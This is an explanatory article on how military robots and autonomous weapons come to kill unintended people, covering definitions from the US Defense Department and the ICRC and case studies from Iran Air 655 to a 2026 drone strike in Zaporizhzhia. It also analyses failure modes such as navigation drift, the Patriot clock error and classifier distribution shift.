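# Accidental killing by military robots, and how to judge whether such robots can be trusted

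## What military robots are and what counts as an accident

A military robot is a machine that armed forces use and that relies on software to sense its surroundings and act on them. Some carry no weapons. Others can kill, sometimes by accident, hitting people nobody meant to harm. In July 2026, a drone that had picked its own target missed it and killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. It is harder to say when a soldier, a commander or an outsider is justified in relying on such a machine, since its inner workings are often opaque and hardly anyone thinks it is conscious.

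Whether a weapon counts as a "killer robot" has little to do with its looks. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that many military drones leave every targeting decision to a person, and that some autonomous weapons contain no artificial intelligence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, counts quite crude devices as autonomous. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists landmines and the close-in defences that armies and navies already use against incoming projectiles. Most autonomous weapons in service attack objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and nearly all have a person watching who can intervene. The ICRC is worried about the drift away from those limits, towards weapons that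 go out and look for targets.

A hypothetical drone of this newer sort is a small aircraft with a camera, an explosive charge and an onboard computer. The computer runs a classifier, software that sorts what a sensor detects into categories, here "armoured vehicle" and "something else". Before launch, an operator enters the boundary of a search area (say ten square kilometres of fields, with a road and two villages), a time limit of forty minutes and a threshold score. As the drone flies back and forth over the area, the classifier gives each object in the picture a score between 0 and 1. The more an object resembles the armoured vehicles in the classifier's training pictures, the higher its score. If an object's score stays above the threshold for several frames in a row, the drone dives on the object and explodes. If this doesn't happen within forty minutes, the drone flies home.

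The ICRC calls the description that triggers a strike a "target profile". It is a generalised pattern, such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. A simple mine's profile may be no more than a certain weight on a plate, which its designers can write down. Nobody wrote down the example drone's profile, which consists of whatever the classifier extracted from thousands of labelled pictures. The drone's builders could list those pictures far more easily than they could describe the pattern.

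### Who picks the target

The same drone can fly under four arrangements, which differ in who picks the target and whether anybody can still stop the attack.

A pilot flying a drone by remote control watches the video, steers and decides what to hit. With target lock, the pilot still chooses the vehicle and marks it on the screen, but software steers the drone for the final seconds and can follow the marked vehicle even if jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and both Russia and Ukraine now use it routinely, Hindustan Times reports. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry ran tests in which each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls.

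A drone with supervised autonomy chooses a target, such as a vehicle, and attacks it unless an operator calls it off. Specialists describe this operator as "on the loop", whereas a person "in the loop" must approve an attack before it happens. A fully autonomous drone operates without a supervisor. Such weapons predate the current AI boom. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters from the early 1990s on. A recent example is the Russian V2U of 2025, which can reportedly find and strike targets without an operator, though this claim comes from Ukrainian intelligence.

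Two drones with the same airframe, camera and computer can fall into different categories, and the evidence that separates them is in the software and in what a person did before the strike. Just Security recounts that the American arms company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each target. An operator who makes that decision is in the loop. The manufacturer of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that appeared in the Libyan civil war, says a human operator carries out its strikes. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that the drone had attacked retreating forces autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.

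### The American and the Red Cross definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense's policy directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. To engage a target is to use force on it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that this edition drops "human" from the 2012 edition's "human operator" but defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to make little difference. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

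The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those that, once a person has activated them, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Both definitions depend mainly on whether the weapon itself selects the target and uses force on it after activation. A drone that only navigates by itself, or stays locked on a vehicle that a person picked, does not meet either definition. A supervised weapon meets both, because an operator's ability to stop an attack does not change how the weapon selects its targets. The ICRC adds that, as a result, the user does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

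The ICRC includes mines, but the American directive does not cover them. The directive governs the Pentagon's own weapons, and American policy does not prohibit autonomous ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2026, Anews reports, they agreed to continue for another two years without starting negotiations on binding rules.

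The U.S. Department of Defense also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Under its directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a general class of targets or a particular model of tank is not. The example drone is therefore an autonomous weapon, because its operator ordered it to attack any armoured vehicle in the area.

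That boundary is less clear once the targets move. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that might launch a swarm of drones at a tank formation scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The person who approved the attack was thinking of the tanks as a group, and the directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may now search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it.

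### When a killing is an accident

The U.S. Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as an attack on people or things that the commander or operator did not mean to target. Fratricide, the killing of one's own or allied forces, is normally one form of it. The definition also covers collateral damage (harm to people and things near the target) beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. So if a commander foresees that a strike will probably kill two bystanders and lawfully accepts this, the bystanders' deaths do not count as an unintended engagement, even though nobody wanted them to die.

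Intent is also harder to establish with the example drone than with a rifle. Its operator decided to attack any armoured vehicles that appeared inside the boundary, but never decided to hit this particular vehicle at this crossroads. An unintended engagement then has to mean a strike on something people did not intend to attack when they activated the drone. The targets they intend are usually a narrower group than the description they enter. In this case, they entered "armoured vehicle" but meant only enemy vehicles whose crews were still fighting.

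Four kinds of death can follow, and they may look identical to the people on the ground. The simplest is a death caused by a malfunction, in which the system does not perform as its designers intended. For example, a coding error lets the drone stray across the boundary, or the classifier gives a tractor a score of 0.94. The U.S. Department of Defense defines "failure" broadly enough to cover the tractor case, even though the code ran properly. The department lists human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield among the causes.

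In other cases the system works correctly, but its target profile is wrong. The classifier may correctly label an object an armoured vehicle when it is an armoured ambulance, or a captured carrier that friendly infantry now drive. Engineers may find no defect in the wreckage, because the mistake was in the profile.

A miss is another kind of accident, in which the drone picks a proper target but explodes somewhere else, among bystanders. A better classifier would not have saved them, but better aim or a rule against attacks near houses might have.

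The remaining possibility is a deliberate unlawful attack, such as when someone sends the drone to attack a crowded market. This is not an accident, because the drone does what its user wants, but the user has a strong motive to claim afterwards that it was.

Some killings fall between deliberate crimes and honest accidents. The ICRC holds that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing", and that nobody can use such a weapon lawfully. On this view, a commander who did not intend to harm civilians may still have broken the law by launching a drone. A death can therefore be called an accident because nobody intended it, even if the commander should not have activated the drone.

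### Who has to judge, and what they can know

Three people face the question of whether to rely on the drone, and they see different parts of it.

The operator activates the drone and watches it if there is a link. The U.S. Department of Defense requires an interface that shows trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the system's, reports the system's status, and gives them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An operator can know where the drone is, what mode it is in and, while the radio works, what the camera shows. But a score of 0.94 on the screen comes with no explanation of how the system reached it, and once jamming cuts the link, the operator knows only what the drone was supposed to do.

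The commander authorises the drone's use. Commanders have information about the area that no classifier has, such as where their own troops are and whether the villagers have left, but they usually know the drone through training and summaries of tests. According to the ICRC, when commanders activate the weapon they must judge whether every strike it could make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. For the example drone, that means forty minutes of traffic on a road past two villages. The ICRC concludes that commanders can make this judgement only under strict limits on the targets and the operating environment.

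The reviewer is a lawyer, official or independent investigator who examines the weapon before it enters service or after something goes wrong. Reviewers have more time than the other two. They can study test records, training pictures and software if the military cooperates, but may have only wreckage if it doesn't. Hindustan Times reports that investigators at Zaporizhzhia could read the drone's code because its computer was unencrypted, but other drones' computers may be encrypted. A reviewer who approves a weapon in advance also can't know what the fields will look like when it is used.

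### Trust, reliance and the inside of the machine

All three might say that they "trust" the drone, but the word can mean either reliance or interpersonal trust. Reliance means depending on something because its behaviour is predictable, without attributing motives to it, as a parachutist relies on a parachute. Interpersonal trust means depending on someone because of what one believes about their values, beliefs and dispositions. A commander who sends a sergeant to search the same fields trusts her to hold her fire if a child is standing beside the vehicle, even if no order mentioned children. If she fires anyway, the commander will probably feel betrayed as well as surprised.

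A system is opaque to people who cannot understand, predict or explain its output. The ICRC calls this the "black-box" challenge, and considers it worse where machine learning lets a weapon's functioning change after an attack has begun. An engineer may be able to explain a failure that the operator cannot. A system can be opaque even if its workings are not secret. Anyone with access can print out the numbers inside the example drone's classifier, but they cannot tell from reading them why a tractor scored 0.94.

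An inner state is anything inside a system that represents the situation or the system's goals and drives its behaviour. The drone's inner states include its estimate of its own position, the score for the object in view and a setting that switches it from searching to diving. Consciousness means having experiences, and a system with inner states need not be conscious. For example, a thermostat has an inner state that tracks the temperature of a room, but few people think it has experiences.

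## What past accidents show

Most of the well-documented accidents involve air defences, where a crew may have only a minute or so to decide whether to fire. The cases differ in how much of that decision was automated. In the oldest of them, people decided to fire using data from the machine.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz, inside Iranian waters, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its Aegis combat system tracked aircraft, helped classify them and matched weapons to targets. When an Iranian airliner appeared on the radar, the crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. About four minutes later they decided to fire, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

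The Aegis data were accurate. According to *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, the system showed the plane climbing, as an airliner would, while the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker would. The Navy and Congress mainly blamed human error under stress. They attributed the error partly to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack ignore or misread evidence that doesn't fit.

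Later researchers attributed more of the mistake to the screens. The Aegis display gave a plane's altitude but did not show whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer, RCA, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. Someone may also have mistaken the shrinking distance to the plane for a shrinking altitude.

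Another possibility is that the crew may have received data about the wrong aircraft. Aegis gives every aircraft a track number, and the airliner's was 4474. Evidence gathered by Kristen Ann Dotterway, a Navy captain, suggests that Aegis switched the airliner to 4131, a number that another ship had entered, and gave 4474 to an American plane landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the Vincennes who then asked about 4474 would have received correct figures for the American plane, which really was descending. If this is what happened, it's a bit misleading to say that the machine was right and the people were wrong, because Aegis had reassigned the number without alerting the people using it.

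### USS Gettysburg

Thirty-six years later, another American cruiser with an Aegis system, USS Gettysburg, shot down a jet from its own strike group. The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen were attacking them with drones and missiles.

Problems began hours before the shot. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts the evening of 21 December 2024, drawing on the Navy's investigation. The carrier launched strikes at around 5 p.m. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., the strike group was without Link 16, the data network its ships and jets use to share information. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend against incoming drones and missiles. The reassignment surprised Gettysburg's captain.

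The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was also unreliable. IFF sends a coded radio query, and the transponder on a friendly aircraft answers it. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch that night didn't know the system had stopped working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shooting.

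By 11.25 p.m., Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft were back on the carrier, but two F/A-18 Super Hornets, labelled "unknown", were still on their way in to land. The crew took the first for an anti-ship cruise missile and fired at it. The two men in the jet watched the missile climb, assumed it was meant for a drone, saw it turn towards them and ejected. A minute later Gettysburg fired at the second jet, and this missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. Nobody died in either attack. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer running the battle watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

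The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Task & Purpose). U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" (sailors speaking up when a superior is making a mistake) on the cruiser. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group.

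None of these findings is about software, but a senior officer told reporters, including The War Zone's, that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. Another said the Navy had since spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Gettysburg's crew still had other evidence that the jets were friendly. But their task was harder in one way than that of the Vincennes crew, who had the right altitude somewhere on their screens. Gettysburg's crew had to notice that information was missing, and a friendly jet whose IFF reply doesn't get through can look much like a missile that never sends one.

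### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots at aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it waits for an operator to authorise each shot, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley is a psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades and led the Army's study of its operators after the 2003 accidents. He thinks Safeguard's approach is poorly suited to the lower sky, where there is far more traffic and a far greater chance of mistakes.

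American forces took the Patriot into Iraq in 2003 expecting heavy missile attacks, but almost everything its crews saw in the air was on their own side. In the first thirty days there were only nine ballistic missile attacks, compared with 41,000 aircraft flights, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* describes the first shootdown. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot's computer classified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters such as the Patriot's. The rules allowed the Patriot's crew to fire in self-defence, and they had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator, Kevin Main and David Williams.

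The Tornado's IFF equipment might have saved its crew, but it had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that British investigators suspected a loss of power, though the equipment seemed to the crew to be working normally. The battery's communications suite might also have saved them, but it was still on its way from the United States. Without it, the soldiers could reach their headquarters only by radio through another battery, and had no wider picture of which aircraft were in the area.

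The British investigators also listed "autonomous" operation of the battery among the causes. FlightGlobal connects the word to the missing communications suite, so it seems to mean that the battery was working without its headquarters, and is not evidence that the computer fired by itself.

Caplin (2004), then a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the misidentification was the immediate cause but that no single cause was to blame. The Aviation Safety Network's accident database lists eight contributory factors from the inquiry, including the criteria the Patriot used to recognise anti-radiation missiles, the crew's training and the route the Tornado had to fly.

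Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. The Army already knew from training exercises that the Patriot had difficulty telling friend from foe. *Machine Failing* quotes a Pentagon advisory board that reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005 and was "puzzled" that the exercises had never led to a proper fix.

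After the Tornado's loss, commanders left the Patriots in automatic mode but ordered crews to keep the launchers on standby, so that no missile could be fired until someone switched a launcher back to "ready". They wanted a second look before each shot.

In early April this precaution contributed to the next death. According to Hawley, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars standing close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". Hawley writes that the officer directing the battalion's fire then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for a possible shot, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The Patriot missile flew to where the ballistic missile should have been and searched for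 it with its own radar. It found a U.S. Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

Other accounts differ. According to a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, which Brookings cites, an operator approved the Patriot's recommendation to fire without independently checking the information. U.S. Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they were firing at an aircraft.

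Hawley studied the accident for the Army, and his version is the most detailed, though he wrote it fourteen years later. The versions may be closer than they look. If an order to ready the launchers was in effect an order to fire, an analyst could reasonably record it as approval. It is still unclear whether anyone on the ground knew they were deciding to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

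### The gun at Lohatla

People often cite an accident in South Africa as an early case of a robot going out of control. On 12 October 2007, during a live-firing exercise at the Lohatla training ground, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun with two 35-millimetre barrels swung away from its intended direction while firing and killed nine South African soldiers. The gun could aim under computer control, and journalists initially suspected the software.

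A military inquiry reportedly traced the Lohatla accident to a mechanical failure instead. If so, the accident had little to do with how machines recognise targets, and a better computer might not have prevented it. Although the case is famous, there is too little public evidence to use it to support claims about autonomous weapons either way.

### Zaporizhzhia

No crew was watching the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A New York Times investigation of the strike, published on 24 August, relies on Ukrainian officials, and on drone experts and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage.

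Operators launched about six small drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. According to Hindustan Times, they sent the drones to an area without marking a target, and the software was to pick one there, most likely the station's propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, one drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded close to people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, died of their injuries.

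Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, sets out the investigators' evidence that nobody was steering the drones. They carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group was transmitting. They contained a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials say its memory held pictures of the terrain for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack.

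A missing antenna is good evidence that no pilot was flying the drone by radio, but weak evidence that the drone chose its own target. A drone that flies to a fixed point by comparing the ground with stored pictures doesn't need an antenna either. The claim about target selection therefore depends on the code, and the public has to trust the experts about what the code does. Meduza also points out that the wreckage Ukrainian officials showed to reporters came from two other drones. The Times article does not show the drone that killed the three civilians.

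Even if the Ukrainian account is right in every detail, the software may have recognised propane tanks correctly. The drone hit a building on the way to them, so the strike counts as a miss. The surest way to prevent the strike would have been not to send an explosive drone to a petrol station next to an apartment building.

People decided to send the robot there, so the word "accident" slightly understates their responsibility. On the question of who intended these deaths, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". This is true, but people who target fuel tanks in a city can foresee that someone nearby may die, whichever tank the software picks.

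### A test car in Arizona

The reports on Zaporizhzhia describe what the drone's software could recognise, but include no record of what it did recognise on that flight. The best moment-by-moment record of recognition software failing before a death comes from a civilian case. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked across a road with a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, published the car's log in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

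The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour and had ample room to stop. The software labelled her a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds before impact, the car's laser scanner detected her too, and the label became "other", meaning an unknown object. At 4.2 seconds the label changed back to "vehicle". Over the next second and a half it switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and at 2.6 seconds it became "bicycle".

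The wrong labels might have mattered less if the software had kept track of where the woman was going. But each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path and treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software predicted that she would continue along the next lane, as a car or a cyclist would. It had no provision for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. For about four seconds, the car's sensors detected her as she walked steadily towards its lane, but the software never predicted that she would enter it.

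At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software again labelled the object "other". The object was partly in the car's way, and the software planned to steer around it. At 1.2 seconds, the software labelled it "bicycle". By then it was fully in the car's lane, and the car had no room left to steer around it. The car still didn't brake, because Uber's engineers had built in a one-second delay before any emergency manoeuvre to prevent hard braking for false alarms. The delay was supposed to give the software time to check the danger, or the human operator time to take over. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down, but it hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

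The operator in the driver's seat had been watching a video on her phone. She took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. Uber also kept the Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

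The changing label delayed the car's braking, but it would delay the example drone's attack, because the drone needs several high scores in a row before it dives. The same fault in a classifier can therefore make one machine safer and another deadly, depending on what the machine does while the classification is uncertain.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Deaths | What the machine did | What people did | What is unclear or disputed |
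|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | Gave correct altitudes, but may have reassigned a track number | Reported a climbing airliner as descending, and fired | Why they misread the data |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | 2 | Classified a jet as an anti-radiation missile | Fired in self-defence | How much each of many causes mattered |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | 1 | Reported a missile that did not exist | Ordered launchers to "ready" in automatic mode | Whether anyone knowingly approved the shot |
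| Oerlikon gun at Lohatla, 2007 | 9 | Swung out of its intended direction while firing | Little reliable public detail | Whether the fault was mechanical or in the computer |
| Uber test car, 2018 | 1 | Kept changing its label for a pedestrian and braked too late | The operator watched her phone | Little about the sequence of events |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | 0 | Lost IFF and data-link information | Took two friendly jets for missiles, and fired | Conclusions that the Navy blacked out |
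| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | 3 | Reportedly sought its own target, and hit a building | Sent it towards a petrol station with no radio link | Whether the drone's code did what Ukrainian experts say |

This list can't give an accident rate because it doesn't show how often the weapons were used without an accident. The Patriot has the closest thing to that data. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, in Arms Control Today, records that it destroyed nine Iraqi missiles in 2003 and shot down two friendly aircraft, so two of its eleven successful engagements (18%) killed people on its own side. *Machine Failing* gets 25% by adding the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot never fired. Dividing the two shootdowns by the 41,000 flights in the war's first month gives about one in 20,000. None of these figures is the chance that a Patriot will fire at a friendly jet in its view. To calculate that,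 we would need to know how many of the 41,000 flights passed within range of a working battery. We can't calculate even a rough rate for drones like the one at Zaporizhzhia, because nobody outside the armies knows how many have flown without killing a bystander.

The list also depends on what militaries choose to publish. Most of these cases are American, probably mainly because the American military discloses more. Even so, the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions in its Gettysburg report and declined to say whom it had punished. The ship's captain left his post in January 2025, and The Washington Times couldn't tell from the report whether the Navy had fired him for cause. *Machine Failing* argues that military boards of inquiry also tend to avoid questioning a system's design, because the officers who sit on them would rather not implicate the senior officials who bought it. The Navy's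 153-page report on the Vincennes refers to the ship's captain more than seventy times and never mentions RCA.

The cases also can't be sorted cleanly into machine errors and human errors. By Hawley's account, the F/A-18 pilot would probably have lived if the radars had not interfered with each other, if the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, or if the officer had remembered which mode they were in. The interference was an equipment fault, the choice of mode was a commander's policy, and the officer's mistake was a lapse of memory during a war. An investigator who calls one of these the cause is partly deciding who should have to fix it.

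## How a military robot comes to kill the wrong person

Anyone judging a drone before it flies has to work forwards from the launch and ask what could go wrong at each step, whereas accident investigators work backwards from a death. The example drone goes through six steps: it navigates, its camera takes pictures, the classifier scores the objects in them, the software selects a target, the drone attacks, and somebody may try to abort the attack. Engineers call each way a step can go wrong a failure mode.

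Most failures kill nobody. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), uses "accident" only for failures that harm people nobody meant to harm, or that harm people at a time or place nobody intended. If the example drone's camera fails over an empty field and the drone flies home, the failure is not an accident.

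### Navigating to the wrong place

The operator's main safeguard is a boundary on a map, which works only if the drone's estimate of its own position is accurate. If an enemy jams the satellite signal, the drone has to estimate its position from its speed and heading. At 20 metres per second, it covers 48 kilometres in forty minutes. If the estimate drifts by 1% of the distance flown, the drone could then be 480 metres from where its software places it. It could attack a friendly unit parked 300 metres outside the boundary, and the classifier would not prevent this, because it would correctly label the unit's carriers as armoured vehicles.

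An enemy can also broadcast false satellite signals (spoofing), or an operator can type in a wrong coordinate. Drift and spoofing should both show up as a disagreement between two estimates of the drone's position, for example one from satellites and one from matching the ground below with stored pictures. The software can compare the two throughout the flight and block any attack if they differ too much. This check is useless if both estimates depend on the same satellite signal, since they'll agree and both be wrong. It also won't catch a mistyped coordinate, so a second person should read back the coordinate entered before launch.

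Testers can easily underestimate drift because it grows over time. A ten-minute test flight would show an error of at most 120 metres, which they might reasonably accept.

### The clock at Dhahran

An error of this kind grew for four days in a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia. On 25 February 1991, the battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers. This was a missed intercept, not an unintended engagement, but few software faults in weapons have such a complete public record. Most of that record comes from *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the U.S. General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress.

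The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To predict a missile's path, the computer had to convert this count into seconds, which meant multiplying it by 0.1. Computers store numbers in binary, and 0.1 has no exact binary form. It runs 0.000110011001100… for ever, much as a third runs 0.333… in decimals. The Patriot's computer had room for only 24 binary digits and dropped the rest. According to *The Patriot Missile Failure*, an online account of the arithmetic, this made the stored value too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error was

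0.000000095 × 3,600,000 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A third of a second matters when the target is a Scud. Once the radar had picked up a possible Scud, the software calculated a "range gate", a window of sky in which the object should appear next if it really was one. The software ignored everything outside the window. The clock error moved the window away from the missile, and GAO calculated by how much:

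| Hours since the computer started | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the missile was outside the window. The last column implies a target moving at about 2,000 metres per second, but elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second. At that speed the final shift would be about 575 metres, which is still enough for the battery to have missed the Scud.

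The slow clock doesn't fully explain the failure, as the computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out a few months later. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if the clock is slow by 0.34 seconds at both, the error should cancel out when the computer subtracts one time from the other. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* reports that an incomplete software change kept this from happening. The Army had designed the Patriot to shoot at aircraft, and when it went to the Gulf, programmers modified the software to cope with much faster missiles. They added a more accurate way to convert the clock's count into seconds, but they didn't insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer was then subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the clock error, which had been fairly harmless, no longer cancelled out and became dangerous.

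The US Army expected Patriots to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. A short test would have missed the problem, because the window would have shifted by only seven metres in an hour. The Israeli army, which had fitted data recorders to its own Patriots, told the Americans on 11 February that the window shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system loses a Scud when the shift reaches 50%, so by simple proportion a Patriot could run for 20 hours before failing. The US Army officials who received the data did not work out this limit, because they assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for that long.

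They wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. In the meantime, the crew could have reset the clock by switching the computer off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

The example drone flies for only forty minutes, but its clock may have been running since a soldier connected the battery in the back of a truck, perhaps two days earlier. Testers who restart the computer before every flight will never see a fault that builds up over those two days. They should leave it running for longer than they think any crew would, and record its errors throughout so that they can see a trend before anything fails.

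### Seeing and classifying

The example drone's camera can fail in ordinary ways, such as mud on the lens or glare from a low sun. Even when the camera works, it may send the classifier pictures unlike those the classifier was trained on. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it is used in.

Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, measured how weather affects software that finds and labels objects in aerial pictures of a simulated city. They trained one detector on 1,000 clear-weather pictures. On new clear-weather pictures, 75% of its detections were right (its precision) and it found 62% of the objects (its recall). On the hardest of three sets of pictures that mixed rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves, precision fell to 16% and recall to 14%. Low precision makes an attack drone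 strike things that aren't tanks, while low recall mostly makes it miss tanks.

Detectors trained on pictures with one dominant kind of bad weather did better on the same set, with a precision of 40% to 46%. The kind of weather made little difference, perhaps because their training pictures also contained a little of every other kind. Ngu and colleagues also tried rules that discard suspicious detections, such as a pedestrian who overlaps with a vehicle. The rules raised the clear-weather detector's precision from 16% to 54% with almost no loss of recall, but they raised the other detectors' precision by at most three points. Even 54% would be far too low for a weapon, though the detectors might do better in real fields and weather than in the simulation.

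A classifier can also do well in tests for the wrong reason. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network to identify ten types of military vehicle in a standard collection of radar images, and it was right 99.1% of the time. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained and tested the network on what was left. It still identified 73.3% of the vehicles from the ground around them, when guessing would have got 10%.

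A network that relies on the background can make mistakes when the background changes. Using a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle models, Shaya trained a network on simple scenes, where it scored 96.8% on images it hadn't seen. In new, more cluttered scenes, it scored 22.8%. A network that was shown only the vehicles scored 30.8% in the new scenes, so the background had made the first network less accurate there. A larger model, pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more in the standard tests and scored 16.8% in the new scenes.

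Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those used in training. It averaged 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. The example drone searches at a shallow angle and then dives, so its view of an object changes most during the dive, when there is least time to reconsider.

One of Shaya's tests had a more worrying result for bystanders. Most vehicle types had training images from the angle being tested, but a few did not. The network identified those few only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had images from that angle. It usually labeled them as one of the types that had such images. If the example drone's makers added many training pictures of tanks from above but none of ambulances, they might make the drone more likely to attack ambulances. This is a guess, because Shaya used radar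 rather than a camera, and the networks could not answer "none of these" when asked for a vehicle type. For the same reasons, none of these percentages is a false alarm rate for the drone.

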